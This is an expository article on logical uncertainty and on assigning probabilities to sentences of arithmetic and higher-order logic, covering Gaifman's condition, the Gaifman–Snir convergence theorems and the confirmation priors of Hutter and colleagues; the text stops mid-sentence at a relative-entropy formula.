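# Probabilities for sentences of formal logic: from Gaifman's measures to logical induction

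## Why certainty about logic is a problem for probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical and logical facts, such as whether a conjecture is true, what a long program will output, or what follows from a set of axioms. Probability theory developed to handle uncertainty about things like dice, weather and the results of experiments, and its rules assume that a person has already worked out all the consequences of what she knows. Since the middle of the twentieth century, logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for ways to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

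Mathematicians hold such degrees of belief all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It is unclear how much they should have raised it, but some guesses of this kind are quite exact. Someone who has tried no divisions can say that a very large number N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives this example and another, the 10^100th digit of π, where most people would give each of the ten digits one chance in ten. Nothing about that digit is random, and nobody has even proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π.

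### Sentences, theories and completions

Most of this work uses the formal language of arithmetic. It has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and "less than"; variables that range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on; and the logical words "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "for all" and "there is". A sentence is a well-formed expression that leaves no variable open, so "there is an x such that x + x = 6" is a sentence but "x is even" is not. Because numbers can encode programs and the steps of their runs, "this program halts on input 5 with output 0" can also be written as a sentence of arithmetic.

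A theory consists of a set of axioms and everything that can be proved from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. One example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms state basic facts about successors (the successor of n is n + 1), addition and multiplication, and include the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. A program can check any proposed proof in PA, so a program can also list the theorems of PA one by one, without end. But no program can determine in finite time, for every sentence, whether it is on the list.

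A sentence is independent of a theory if neither it nor its negation can be proved from the theory's axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent theory with enough arithmetic, and with axioms that a program can list, has independent sentences. One example is the sentence that PA is consistent, which means that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1 from PA's axioms. This sentence is independent of PA if those axioms are true of the natural numbers, as nearly all mathematicians assume. One can therefore add either the sentence or its negation to PA without contradiction.

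Suppose someone does this for every sentence in turn, adding the sentence if it is consistent with what is already there and adding its negation if it is not. The result is a completion of PA, a consistent extension that decides every sentence of the language. PA has infinitely many completions. One contains exactly the sentences that are true of the ordinary natural numbers. Others contain the sentence that PA is inconsistent, and they describe number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. More generally, a world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues include inconsistent assignments among the worlds, because a reasoner with limited time cannot immediately tell which ones are inconsistent.

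A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x, F(x)", where a finite computation can check F for any particular number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. If it were false, a finite computation could confirm a counterexample, and PA would refute the conjecture. It follows that any Π1 sentence independent of PA is true. A Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that F(x, y)". An example is the twin prime conjecture, that for all x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. A finite search by itself cannot settle this conjecture, because failing to find the next pair may only mean that the search has not gone far enough.

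The last distinction is between computable and limit-computable assignments of probabilities. An assignment is computable if a program, given any sentence and a desired precision, halts with the sentence's probability to within that precision. It is limit-computable (also called Δ2) if a program can produce, for each sentence, an endless series of guesses that converges to its probability, even if there is no known bound on the current guess's error. For example, the assignment that gives theorems 1 and all other sentences 0 is limit-computable. A program can start by guessing 0 for a sentence, search through all proofs, and switch to 1 if it finds a proof of that sentence. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but someone who still sees 0 after a million years of searching cannot tell whether it is final.

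In that example the guess can only rise. In general it may move up and down, and Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) point out in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that an observer then does not even know whether the limit is above or below the current guess. They compare this with statistical estimates from large samples, which also reach the truth only in the limit, but statisticians know how fast those estimates approach it.

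### Coherence

An assignment P of probabilities is coherent with respect to a theory if it obeys three rules, which Garrabrant and colleagues take from the logician Haim Gaifman's work of 1964:

- If the theory proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

The familiar laws of probability follow. Since φ and "not φ" exclude each other, and "φ or not φ" is a theorem, their probabilities add up to 1. It also follows that if the theory proves "if φ then ψ", then P(φ) is at most P(ψ), and this consequence causes most of the problems below. It holds because φ and "not ψ" then exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) is the probability of "φ or not ψ" and cannot exceed 1. P(φ) is therefore at most 1 − P(not ψ), which equals P(ψ). Other lists of rules are equivalent. Yuan's, for instance, requires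 that equivalent sentences have equal probability and that P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

A language with only two atomic sentences, a and b, can show what a coherent assignment looks like. Atomic sentences contain no logical words, and in this language no axiom connects the two. Each can be true or false, so there are four possible combinations.

| a | b | Weight | "a or b" | "if a then b" |
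|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.4 | true | true |
| true | false | 0.2 | true | false |
| false | true | 0.3 | true | true |
| false | false | 0.1 | false | true |

If P is coherent, the probabilities of "a and b", "a and not b", "not a and b" and "not a and not b" add up to 1, because logic alone proves that exactly one of these sentences is true. These probabilities are the weights in the table, which uses example numbers. Every other consistent sentence of the language is equivalent to one of the four or to several of them joined by "or", so its probability is the sum of the weights in the rows where it is true. In this example, P(a) is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, P(b) is 0.7, P(a or b) is 0.9 and P(if a then b) is 0.8. Conversely, any four nonnegative weights that add up to 1 give a coherent assignment.

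Incoherence is not always obvious. Someone who assigns probability 0.6 to a, 0.7 to b and 0.2 to "a and b" may see nothing wrong. But the first three rows of the truth table (both true, only a true, only b true) then have weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1, so the last row would need a weight of −0.1.

Adding the axiom "if a then b" rules out the second row, which must then get weight 0, and the remaining three rows share all the weight. For the full language of arithmetic, the rows are the completions of PA. Although there are infinitely many of them, coherent probabilities still come from weighting the rows. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) credits Gaifman with the proof that a coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to give sentences truth values. The choice of weights affects only the probabilities of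 independent sentences. Theorems are true in every completion, so they have probability 1 whatever the weights.

### The 87,653rd digit of π

Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", an example from *Logical Induction*. PA can express φ using a program that computes the digits of π. Suppose that φ is true. Then writing out the program's run step by step gives a proof of φ in PA. PA therefore also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ", because a conditional holds whenever its second half does. By the inequality above, P(1 + 1 = 2) is at most P(φ). Since P(1 + 1 = 2) is 1, P(φ) is also 1.

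A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before computing anything. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to "not φ" shows that P(φ) must be 0. The answer most people would give, one in ten, is incoherent either way. The same argument applies to the output of any program that halts, since PA proves the correct output however long the program takes. This certainty of every theorem, however hard the proof, is called logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

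A person may not know even a trivial fact at a given moment. Someone who sees a long row of ones joined by plus signs, for example, has to stop and count them to tell whether the sum is even.

The usual argument for coherence does not help here. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability by arguing that a person whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets (a "Dutch book") on which she is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker can also guarantee a profit from someone who gives φ probability 0.1, simply by computing the digit. If he finds a 7, he buys from her for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if φ is true. She loses 90 cents because he has done a calculation that she has not, which hardly shows that her opinion was unreasonable.

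Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish this kind of ignorance from the ordinary kind with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. A person knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but is unsure of its output. She may be unsure because a coin toss she did not see determined the input. Thinking won't help her then, but she can look at the coin and use Bayes' theorem to revise her probabilities. Or she may be unsure because the algorithm computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and she has not had time to work through it. In that case she has nothing to observe, and thinking longer can and should change her probabilities.

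A coherent assignment over PA contains some uncertainty about mathematics, which Yuan describes as uncertainty about which of the models of PA (the number systems in which all its axioms hold) is the "true" natural numbers. Bayesian updating can reduce this uncertainty. For example, conditioning on the sentence that PA is consistent rules out every model in which that sentence is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. But the assignment cannot represent a mathematician who changes her mind because she has proved something that already followed from what she believed.

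### Four demands

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, ask what probabilities other sentences should get once some sentences have theirs. The three coherence rules alone rarely determine this, so writers on the subject have proposed further requirements. *Logical Induction* collects seventeen desiderata from the literature, including good calibration, trust in one's own later judgement, and sensible answers to questions about impossible cases. Four requirements are enough to distinguish the main proposals.

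The first requirement is coherence. A proposal may meet it outright, or may only describe a series of opinions that becomes coherent in the limit. *Inductive Coherence* recommends the second reading, in which a coherent assignment represents what a reasoner would know after thinking forever and having proved everything provable and refuted everything refutable.

A reasoner should also learn general laws from their instances. As more even numbers turn out to be sums of two primes, its probability for Goldbach's conjecture should rise, and if it takes in all the instances, that probability should approach 1. The strict version of this demand is the Gaifman condition, which sets the probability of "for all x, F(x)" equal to the limit of the probabilities of "F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)". Coherence does not guarantee this. The consistency of PA, written as "for all x, x is not the code of a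 proof of 0 = 1", is again a counterexample. PA proves each instance, so a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every finite conjunction of them. But the general sentence is independent of PA, so a coherent assignment can give it any probability, including 0, by mixing completions that contain it with completions that contain its negation.

A reasoner should also give a probability above 0 to every sentence that is consistent with the theory. An assignment with this property is called non-dogmatic. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of 0. The probability of φ given evidence e is P(φ and e) divided by P(e), and if P(φ) is 0, then so is P(φ and e). Statisticians call the corresponding advice Cromwell's law, which reserves 0 and 1 for what is logically false or logically true. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the advice to a reasoner who is still finding out what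 is logically true, and ask that it assign 0 or 1 to a sentence only after a refutation or a proof.

Finally, a program should be able to compute the probabilities, and they should be sensible even before a proof is found. People have long wanted a program for this. Mercier and colleagues quote the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought of a system of inductive logic as the design for a "learning machine". But a program that only eventually reaches the right values is easy to write. The one described earlier, which guesses 0 until it finds a proof and 1 from then on, ends up with the right value for every theorem but gives no useful estimate before it finds the proof.

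*Logical Induction* gives another such case. One sentence states that a certain slow program returns 0 on input 7, and another states that it returns 1. A reasoner could assign both probability 1 until the program finishes, correct itself then, and still be coherent in the limit. A better reasoner would see that the two sentences exclude each other and keep the sum of their probabilities at or below 1 long before it knew the output. Where it knows of no relation that bears on the answer, it should go by how often similar sentences are true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, gives the standard illustration in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. The reasoner should assign roughly 10% to "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", because it has observed, though not proved, that the digits of π tend to be evenly spread.

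## Gaifman's measures on sentences, 1964 to 1982

In standard probability theory, an event is a set of possible outcomes, whatever language is used to describe it. Early attempts to assign probabilities to sentences rather than events used very weak languages. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the first programme of this kind. Carnap's language had names for individuals and a few predicates such as "is red", but it lacked the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". He also required probabilities to stay the same when individuals swap names, which ruled out most probability assignments.

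Jerzy Łoś followed *On the axiomatic treatment of probability* (1955) with *Semantic representation of the probability of formulas in formalized theories* (1963), which connected the probability of a formula with the models in which it holds. Fenstad thought the proof Łoś had outlined in a lecture in Stockholm was incomplete, and gave a full one in *Algebraic Logic and the Foundation of Probability* (1964). Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) treated languages with quantifiers and arbitrary coherent probabilities, and most later work starts from his version.

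### From sentences to models

In a truth table, weights can go on single rows, but in arithmetic they have to go on sets of models. PA has more completions than any infinite list can hold, and a coherent assignment may give each one weight 0, just as a dart has probability 0 of landing on any exact point of a board. A measure is a rule that assigns weights to sets so that the weight of a union of separate sets is the sum of their weights, even for an infinite list of sets. Gaifman proved that coherent assignments to sentences correspond to measures on models.

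A probability measure on models gives each sentence φ a probability P(φ), the measure of the set of models in which φ is true. P is coherent because theorems are true in all models, contradictions are true in none, and two sentences that exclude each other are true in disjoint sets of models.

The other direction takes more work, and Fenstad sets out the steps. Given P, Fenstad assigns the number P(φ) to the set of models of φ. Sentences with the same models are provably equivalent and have the same probability, so no set gets two different numbers. Coherence also ensures that the numbers add up over finitely many disjoint sets. A theorem of Constantin Carathéodory then extends them to a full measure, provided that they approach 0 along every shrinking sequence of sets that have no model in common. This condition holds because if infinitely many sentences have no common model, they imply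 a contradiction, and its proof uses only finitely many of them. The sets in such a sequence are therefore empty after finitely many steps, and their numbers are 0 from then on.

Fenstad's theorem also covers expressions with a free variable, such as "x is red". Each model has its own probability for "x is red", and the overall probability is the average of these probabilities over the models.

### The Gaifman condition

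Written as a formula, the condition that closes the gap between a general law and its instances is:

P(for all x, F(x)) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)), as n → ∞.

The law implies each of the finite conjunctions, so its probability is already at most that of each conjunction. The condition adds that the law's probability is no lower than the limit of theirs. An equivalent version sets the probability of "there is an x such that F(x)" equal to the limit of the probabilities of "F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)" as n grows.

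A coherent assignment can break the condition. Suppose a language has the names 0, 1, 2 and so on and the predicate "is red". In model A, every object has a name and is red. Model B has the same red objects and a blue one with no name. Each model has weight 1/2. The resulting assignment is coherent because it comes from weights on models. Every instance, such as "object 0 is red", has probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of instances, but "everything is red" has probability 1/2. When the law is the consistency of PA, the unnamed counterexamples, like the blue object here, are extra numbers in some completions.

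The condition can fail even when every object has a name, although Mercier and colleagues claim otherwise. Suppose that there are infinitely many objects, all named, that exactly one of them is not red, and that someone thinks each is equally likely to be the exception. Infinitely many equal probabilities have a finite total only if each is 0, so she gives every instance "object n is red" probability 1 and the law "every object is red" probability 0. She is still coherent, since coherence only concerns finitely many sentences at a time. Mercier and colleagues' proof relies on a measure that adds up over infinitely many sets of these models, but Gaifman and Snir derive such a measure only for assignments that already satisfy the condition. The condition therefore combines the assumption that the named objects are all that matter with the assumption that probabilities add up over infinitely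 many cases.

### How simple sentences fix the rest

The second part of Gaifman's result is that, under the condition, the probabilities of sentences without quantifiers determine those of all other sentences. The proof removes one layer of quantifiers at a time.

The calculation starts from the probabilities of conjunctions of atomic sentences and their negations, such as "toss 0 is heads and toss 1 is not heads". Every sentence without quantifiers is equivalent to mutually exclusive conjunctions of this kind joined by "or", so its probability is the sum of their probabilities. For a sentence with one quantifier, Gaifman's condition gives the probability as a limit of probabilities already known.

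Two quantifiers require two limits. The probability of "for all x there is a y such that F(x, y)" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that each of 0, 1, …, n has a suitable y. For a fixed n, that probability is the limit, as m grows, of the probability that each of 0, 1, …, n has a suitable y no greater than m. This last condition involves finitely many cases, so it can be written without quantifiers. Every sentence can be rewritten with its quantifiers at the front, so the procedure works for all of them, and each change between "for all" and "there is" adds another limit.

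For a fair coin tossed forever, the sentence "heads comes up infinitely often" can be written as "for all x there is a y greater than x such that toss y is heads". For fixed n and m, with m greater than n, the probability that heads comes up at least once from toss n + 1 to toss m is 1 − (1/2)^(m−n). As m grows, this approaches 1 for every n, so the whole sentence has probability 1. The sentence "every toss is heads" has probability 0, because the probability that the first n + 1 tosses are all heads is (1/2)^(n+1), which approaches 0 as n grows.

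Scott and Krauss (1966) extended Gaifman's work to languages that allow infinitely long sentences, in which "and" or "or" joins an infinite list of sentences. In such a language "F(0) and F(1) and F(2) and …" is itself a sentence, and its probability is the limit on the right-hand side of the condition. The condition therefore requires the law and this infinite conjunction to have the same probability. Scott and Krauss, who also gave the condition its name, wanted to carry the standard concepts of logic over to probability, with ordinary truth values as the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. But they noted that many theorems of modern probability concern expectations and limits, and were unsure that probabilities of formulas alone capture what is essential in the subject. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, found even their infinitary language too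 narrow for modern probability theory and proposed going beyond formal languages altogether.

### Arithmetic with observations

Gaifman and Snir enriched the language differently, by adding a finite number of empirical symbols to arithmetic. One such symbol could be a predicate H, where H(13) means that the 13th toss of a coin is heads. All their models contain exactly the ordinary natural numbers, with the usual addition and multiplication, and differ only in empirical facts such as how the coin lands.

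This language can express many hypotheses, such as "toss n is heads exactly when n is prime" or "heads comes up half the time in the long run." Since numbers can encode fractions, a two-place predicate can describe a sequence of measurements or the path of a particle.

To set up a prior (the probabilities someone has before seeing any evidence), it is enough to choose coherent values for what Gaifman and Snir call elementary sentences. These are the atomic empirical sentences and whatever one can build from them with "not", "and" and "or". If a coin has probability p of landing heads and the tosses are independent, a conjunction that specifies k heads and l tails gets p^k(1 − p)^l. The Gaifman condition then fixes the probability of every other sentence. (If the language has empirical function symbols, such as "the number shown on the nth spin", the values must also make it certain that each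 spin shows some number.)

Their convergence theorem concerns what happens as the atomic facts come in one by one. For every sentence ψ of the language, with probability 1,

P(ψ given the first n atomic facts) → 1 if ψ is true, and → 0 if ψ is false.

Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Her prior probability for "every toss is heads" is 1/2. After ten heads it is 1024/1025, and a single tail makes it 0. The theorem extends this convergence to sentences with any number of quantifiers, including those that no finite set of observations could settle.

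The proof has two parts. First, the probabilities must converge. In the example, the first toss is heads with probability 3/4, which would raise the probability of the law from 1/2 to 2/3. Otherwise the probability drops to 0. The average of the two outcomes is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the same as the starting value. Conditional probabilities always have this property, and a sequence that has it is called a martingale. With probability 1, a martingale of this kind does not keep swinging between, say, 0.4 and 0.6 for ever. Suppose it did so with positive probability. Someone could then buy a ticket on ψ whenever the price fell below 0.4 and sell it whenever the price rose above 0.6. She would gain at least 0.2 each time and could lose at most 0.4 on the last ticket, so her expected profit would eventually be positive. But the expected profit from trading at these prices is zero.

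Second, the limit is 1 if ψ is true in the model and 0 if it is false. The limit equals the probability of ψ given all the atomic facts. Every object in these models has a name, so the atomic facts determine the model, and the model determines whether ψ is true.

Gaifman and Snir also show that if two people give probability 0 to the same sentences, their opinions merge as evidence comes in. With probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities, over all sentences, shrinks to 0. This holds for the definable priors discussed below; other priors need a somewhat stronger assumption. The two people's probabilities for the next toss may keep changing, since the results might alternate between heads and tails, but they will come to be nearly equal each time. The theorem also covers procedures that choose the next test based on earlier results, provided that the tests can eventually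 tell any two models apart, except with probability 0.

"With probability 1" here means with probability 1 under the person's own prior. If every toss of a coin comes up heads, someone who was certain that the coin is fair and its tosses independent will still expect tails half the time after a million tosses. This does not contradict the theorem, because her prior gave probability 0 to every toss coming up heads. Gaifman and Snir call such results an "inner justification", which does not justify the choice of prior. They also point out that without further assumptions nobody can say how long convergence will take.

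### The price of an open mind

It therefore matters a great deal which hypotheses start with a probability above 0. Gaifman and Snir found that a prior that gives more hypotheses a probability above 0 has to be harder to define. They rank priors by how hard it is to define their values on elementary sentences. Computable priors are at the bottom, limit-computable priors come next, and each further level allows another limit.

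Every computable prior gives probability 0 to some simple and consistent law. One such law comes from a program that goes through the coin tosses in order. Before each toss, the program computes the prior's probability of heads given the sequence so far, and picks tails if this is above one half and heads otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, and the language can express the law that the tosses follow it. But the prior gives each new result in the sequence a probability of at most about one half, however many earlier tosses have fitted the law.

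A program can only approximate the probabilities and may err when one is very close to 1/2, so the exact bound is 1/2 + 1/k, for any k chosen in advance. With k = 4, the first twenty results together have probability at most 0.75^20, about 0.003, and the law has probability 0. Gaifman and Snir credit Putnam with the idea for this argument, which he had used to prove a weaker claim.

Mixing the prior half and half with another that is certain of the missing law produces a computable prior that gives the law a probability of at least 1/2. The same argument then produces another law to which the mixture gives probability 0, so there is always a less dogmatic computable prior.

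If a program can list a set of computable sequences, some computable prior gives every sequence on the list a positive probability, for example by weighting them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The argument above shows that no computable prior can do this for all computable sequences. Gaifman and Snir left open what happens within narrower classes, such as whether a "primitive recursive" prior (one computable using only loops whose length is fixed before they start) could give positive probability to every primitive recursive sequence.

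If the language has empirical predicates but no empirical function symbols, some limit-computable prior, one level above the computable ones, gives positive probability to every consistent Π1 sentence, including those about the empirical predicates. Another limit-computable prior is a weighted mixture of all the computable priors, so it is at least as open-minded as each of them. Likewise, each higher level has a prior at least as open-minded as every prior on the level below.

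But no prior that arithmetic can define, at any level, is fully non-dogmatic in this setting. Every such prior gives probability 0 to one consistent Π2 sentence, which states that a predicate T holds of exactly those numbers that code true sentences of arithmetic. If a definable prior gave this sentence positive probability, then an arithmetical sentence would be true exactly when the prior gave positive probability to "T is as described, and T holds of this sentence's code". Arithmetic could then define its own truth, which Alfred Tarski had shown to be impossible.

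### No doubt about arithmetic

In these results, "definable" refers only to a prior's values on elementary sentences. Gaifman and Snir needed this restriction because all their models contain the ordinary numbers. A prior therefore gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, and by Tarski's theorem no arithmetical formula can define all of these values. The restriction looks harmless because the values on elementary sentences determine all the others.

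The prior for independent tosses of a fair coin counts as computable, but nobody today knows what probability it gives the sentence "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, toss 0 is heads". The probability is 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 1 if it is false. More generally, a computable prior guarantees only that the probabilities of sentences with one quantifier are limit-computable, and each further change of quantifier can add another level of difficulty.

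Mercier and colleagues object that definable priors in this sense represent opinions only about non-arithmetical matters, which defeats the purpose of including arithmetic. This is too harsh given Gaifman and Snir's aims. They needed arithmetic to state hypotheses about coins and measurements, and for that purpose they could treat it as settled. But the objection is right about anyone who is uncertain of the mathematics itself. Coherence over PA requires certainty about every theorem, and Gaifman and Snir's framework also requires certainty about truths that PA cannot prove, such as PA's consistency. Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture each have probability 0 or 1 from the start, and no evidence can change that. Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004, with a proposal for assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements when the reasoner's resources are limited.

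## Hutter and colleagues' prior that can confirm universal laws, 2012 to 2013

Gaifman and Snir's method starts from a probability for every elementary sentence, but most reasoners have opinions about only a handful of sentences, some of them with quantifiers. Someone might be certain that there are infinitely many natural numbers, almost certain that all electrons have the same charge, and unsure about everything else. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (*Journal of Applied Logic*, December 2013), Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther look for a way to extend such opinions to every sentence of a language.

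They want the extension to meet six conditions. It should agree with the reasoner's existing opinions, come from a consistent method of inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when those opinions all have probability 0 or 1. It should also allow Bayesian updating, approach the truth as evidence accumulates and, in particular, let evidence confirm laws of the form "for all x, F(x)". Earlier systems had the most trouble with the last condition. In *Unifying probability and logic for learning* (2013), a short workshop version of the same work, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues write that the inability to confirm such laws "has plagued most if not all systems so far".

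### Quantifying over properties

The variables of PA range only over numbers. Higher-order logic also has variables for properties and functions, and Hutter and colleagues regard it as the formal version of everyday mathematics. PA needs infinitely many axioms for induction, one for each property its language can describe, but higher-order logic needs only a single sentence that begins "for every property p". All the axioms then fit into one conjunction, and if a prior gives this conjunction a positive probability, a reasoner can adopt the whole theory by conditioning on it. Higher-order logic can also describe probability distributions, so a reasoner can be 90% sure of the sentence "this coin has a one-half chance of landing heads".

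If "every property" meant every set of numbers, the step from coherent probabilities to measures on models would fail. That step depends on compactness, the fact that if an infinite set of sentences has no model, some finite subset has none either. Hutter and colleagues therefore follow the logician Leon Henkin and allow models in which the variables for properties and functions range over a smaller collection. This restores compactness, and most of their results hold in any logic that has it.

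### Counterexamples with names

The wishes about learning lead to two requirements, the Gaifman condition and a form of non-dogmatism.

Hutter and colleagues call a model separating if any two different functions that have names in the language also differ at some named argument. In a separating model, every false law has a named counterexample. They prove that a coherent assignment satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when its measure gives weight 0 to non-separating models. This explains the odd case of the person who thinks that exactly one of infinitely many named objects is not red, and that each is equally likely to be the exception. The measure corresponding to her probabilities puts all its weight on models in which the exception has no name, although she believes that every object has one.

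Their case for non-dogmatism draws on a principle of the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Cournot held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if it has probability 0. It follows that whatever can happen should have a probability above 0. If "can happen" means "is consistent", this is full non-dogmatism, which can conflict with the Gaifman condition. Suppose a language has one name, a, and one predicate, "is red". The sentence "a is red, but something is not" is consistent, so a non-dogmatic assignment gives it a positive probability. But the Gaifman condition gives it probability 0, because no named object could be the exception. In arithmetic, the sentence that PA is inconsistent causes the same conflict, because it holds only in models with extra numbers that no numeral names.

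Hutter and colleagues therefore require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in at least one separating model. They call this the Cournot condition. It depends on which names the language has, so they omit from their logic the operator "the x such that …", which many versions of higher-order logic include. Suppose a model has extra numbers and a property B holds of all numbers except one of the extra ones. With the operator, the phrase "the number that is not B" would name the exception. The reasoner would then have to check cases beyond B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, and no run of ordinary instances would make her sure of the law.

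### Why instances then confirm a law

Suppose a reasoner learns that F(0), F(1), …, F(n) all hold. The law "for all x, F(x)" implies each of them, so by the definition of conditional probability

P(law given F(0), …, F(n)) = P(law) / P(F(0) and … and F(n)).

As n grows, the denominator falls towards a limit of at least P(law). The ratio approaches 1 exactly when this limit equals P(law) and P(law) is above 0. The Gaifman condition ensures the equality, and the Cournot condition ensures that P(law) is above 0 if the law is true in some separating model.

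Without the Gaifman condition, a law can have a good starting probability that observing its instances never raises. In the earlier example with the unnamed blue object, the probability of "everything is red" stays at 1/2 no matter how many red objects are seen.

Conversely, a coherent assignment that can confirm every law true in some separating model must satisfy both conditions. Part of the proof uses the fact that any sentence ψ is equivalent to the law "for all x, ψ and x = x". An assignment that can confirm all such laws must therefore give a positive probability to every sentence with a separating model, whether or not it looks like a law.

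Some critics reject conditions on infinitely many cases because all experience is finite. Hutter and colleagues reply that it is usually easier to prove results about limits first and refine them later, and that such conditions can help find good priors for finite evidence.

### Black ravens

If a reasoner treats the colour of each raven in an infinite sequence as the toss of a fair coin, she gives the law "all ravens are black" probability 0, just as "every toss is heads" has probability 0. However many black ravens she has seen, she still gives the next one a 1/2 probability of being black and remains certain that some raven is not black.

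Now suppose she gives the law a probability of 0.1 and keeps the fair coins for the remaining 0.9. The probability that the first n ravens are black is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^n. This approaches 0.1, the probability of the law, as the Gaifman condition requires. After five black ravens, the law has probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/32), or about 0.78.

| Black ravens seen | Probability of seeing them | Probability of the law | Probability that the next is black |
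|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

A statistical model can predict the color of the next raven well and still never confirm the law that all ravens are black. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* describes the usual model, in which an unknown fraction θ of all ravens is black and every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. Under this model, the first n ravens are all black with probability 1/(n + 1). After ten black ravens, the next one is black with probability 11/12, but the law still has probability 0 because its initial probability was 0. Li, in *How to confirm “all ravens are black”?*, finds the same failure in Carnap's family of inductive methods. Li's remedy is a prior devised by Ray Solomonoff, which gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce.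 This prior confirms the law in any computable world where all ravens are black.

The mixture in the table can confirm this one law, but it gives probability 0 to "every raven except the third is black" and to "exactly the even-numbered ravens are black". Adding a share for each of these would still leave out infinitely many laws. Hutter and colleagues saw no simple rule for spreading probability over individual ravens that would make every law confirmable. They conclude that anyone designing a prior has to consider quantified sentences from the start, even if they only want to predict the next raven.

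### A prior for every law at once

Hutter and colleagues list all sentences that are true in some separating model, and for each one they pick a separating model in which it is true. The model for the i-th sentence gets weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first three weights are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. The weights add up to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), so everything in the sum cancels except the initial 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

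The i-th sentence is true in its own model, so its probability is at least 1/(i(i + 1)) and the Cournot condition holds. The Gaifman condition holds because all the weight is on separating models.

But the probabilities depend on the order of the list and the choice of models, which are both arbitrary. If "all ravens are black" is the thousandth sentence, the construction guarantees it a prior probability of only about one in a million. Its probability will still converge to 1 as more black ravens are observed, but the theorem doesn't show how quickly. Hutter and colleagues call these priors good "at least asymptotically".

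The prior also leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic once a reasoner conditions on the axioms of PA. In the remaining models, the only named numbers are the ordinary ones, and a law of arithmetic is true exactly when all its ordinary instances are. The models therefore agree on every arithmetical sentence. Goldbach's conjecture has probability 0 or 1 before she checks any even numbers, as it does for Gaifman and Snir, so she cannot learn about primes from instances as she can about ravens.

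Another construction in the paper avoids having to pick models. It goes through all sentences in order and divides the probability between each sentence and its negation, forming a branching tree. A combination of sentences with no separating model gets probability 0. Whenever a branch adds the negation of a universal law, the next step specifies a counterexample and gives it all of the branch's probability. This ensures that the Gaifman condition holds, but it gives probability 0 to the possibility that the law fails only for other objects. Hutter and colleagues fix this by mixing infinitely many trees, each of which starts by giving probability 1 to a different sentence from the list.

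### Extending a few opinions to all sentences

A reasoner with such a prior may also have specific probabilities for n particular sentences. A truth table for these sentences has 2^n rows. Her probabilities extend to a coherent assignment exactly when there are nonnegative weights for the rows that add up to 1, are 0 for every inconsistent row, and add up, over the rows where a given sentence is true, to her probability for that sentence.

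Two simpler tests can miss a problem. The first requires every contradiction to have probability zero. The second requires a sentence to be at least as probable as the total for any mutually exclusive sentences that each imply it, and exactly as probable as that total if it is equivalent to their disjunction. The person who assigns 0.6 to a, 0.7 to b and 0.2 to "a and b" passes both tests, but no nonnegative weights fit her probabilities. Hutter and colleagues prove that the two tests are enough if, for any two of the sentences, either they exclude each other or one implies the other. Her sentences don't meet this condition, because a and b can both be true and neither implies the other.

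When an extension exists there are usually many, and the paper recommends the one that departs least from the prior. It measures departure by relative entropy. If Q is the prior and P a candidate, their relative entropy over a set of combinations c is

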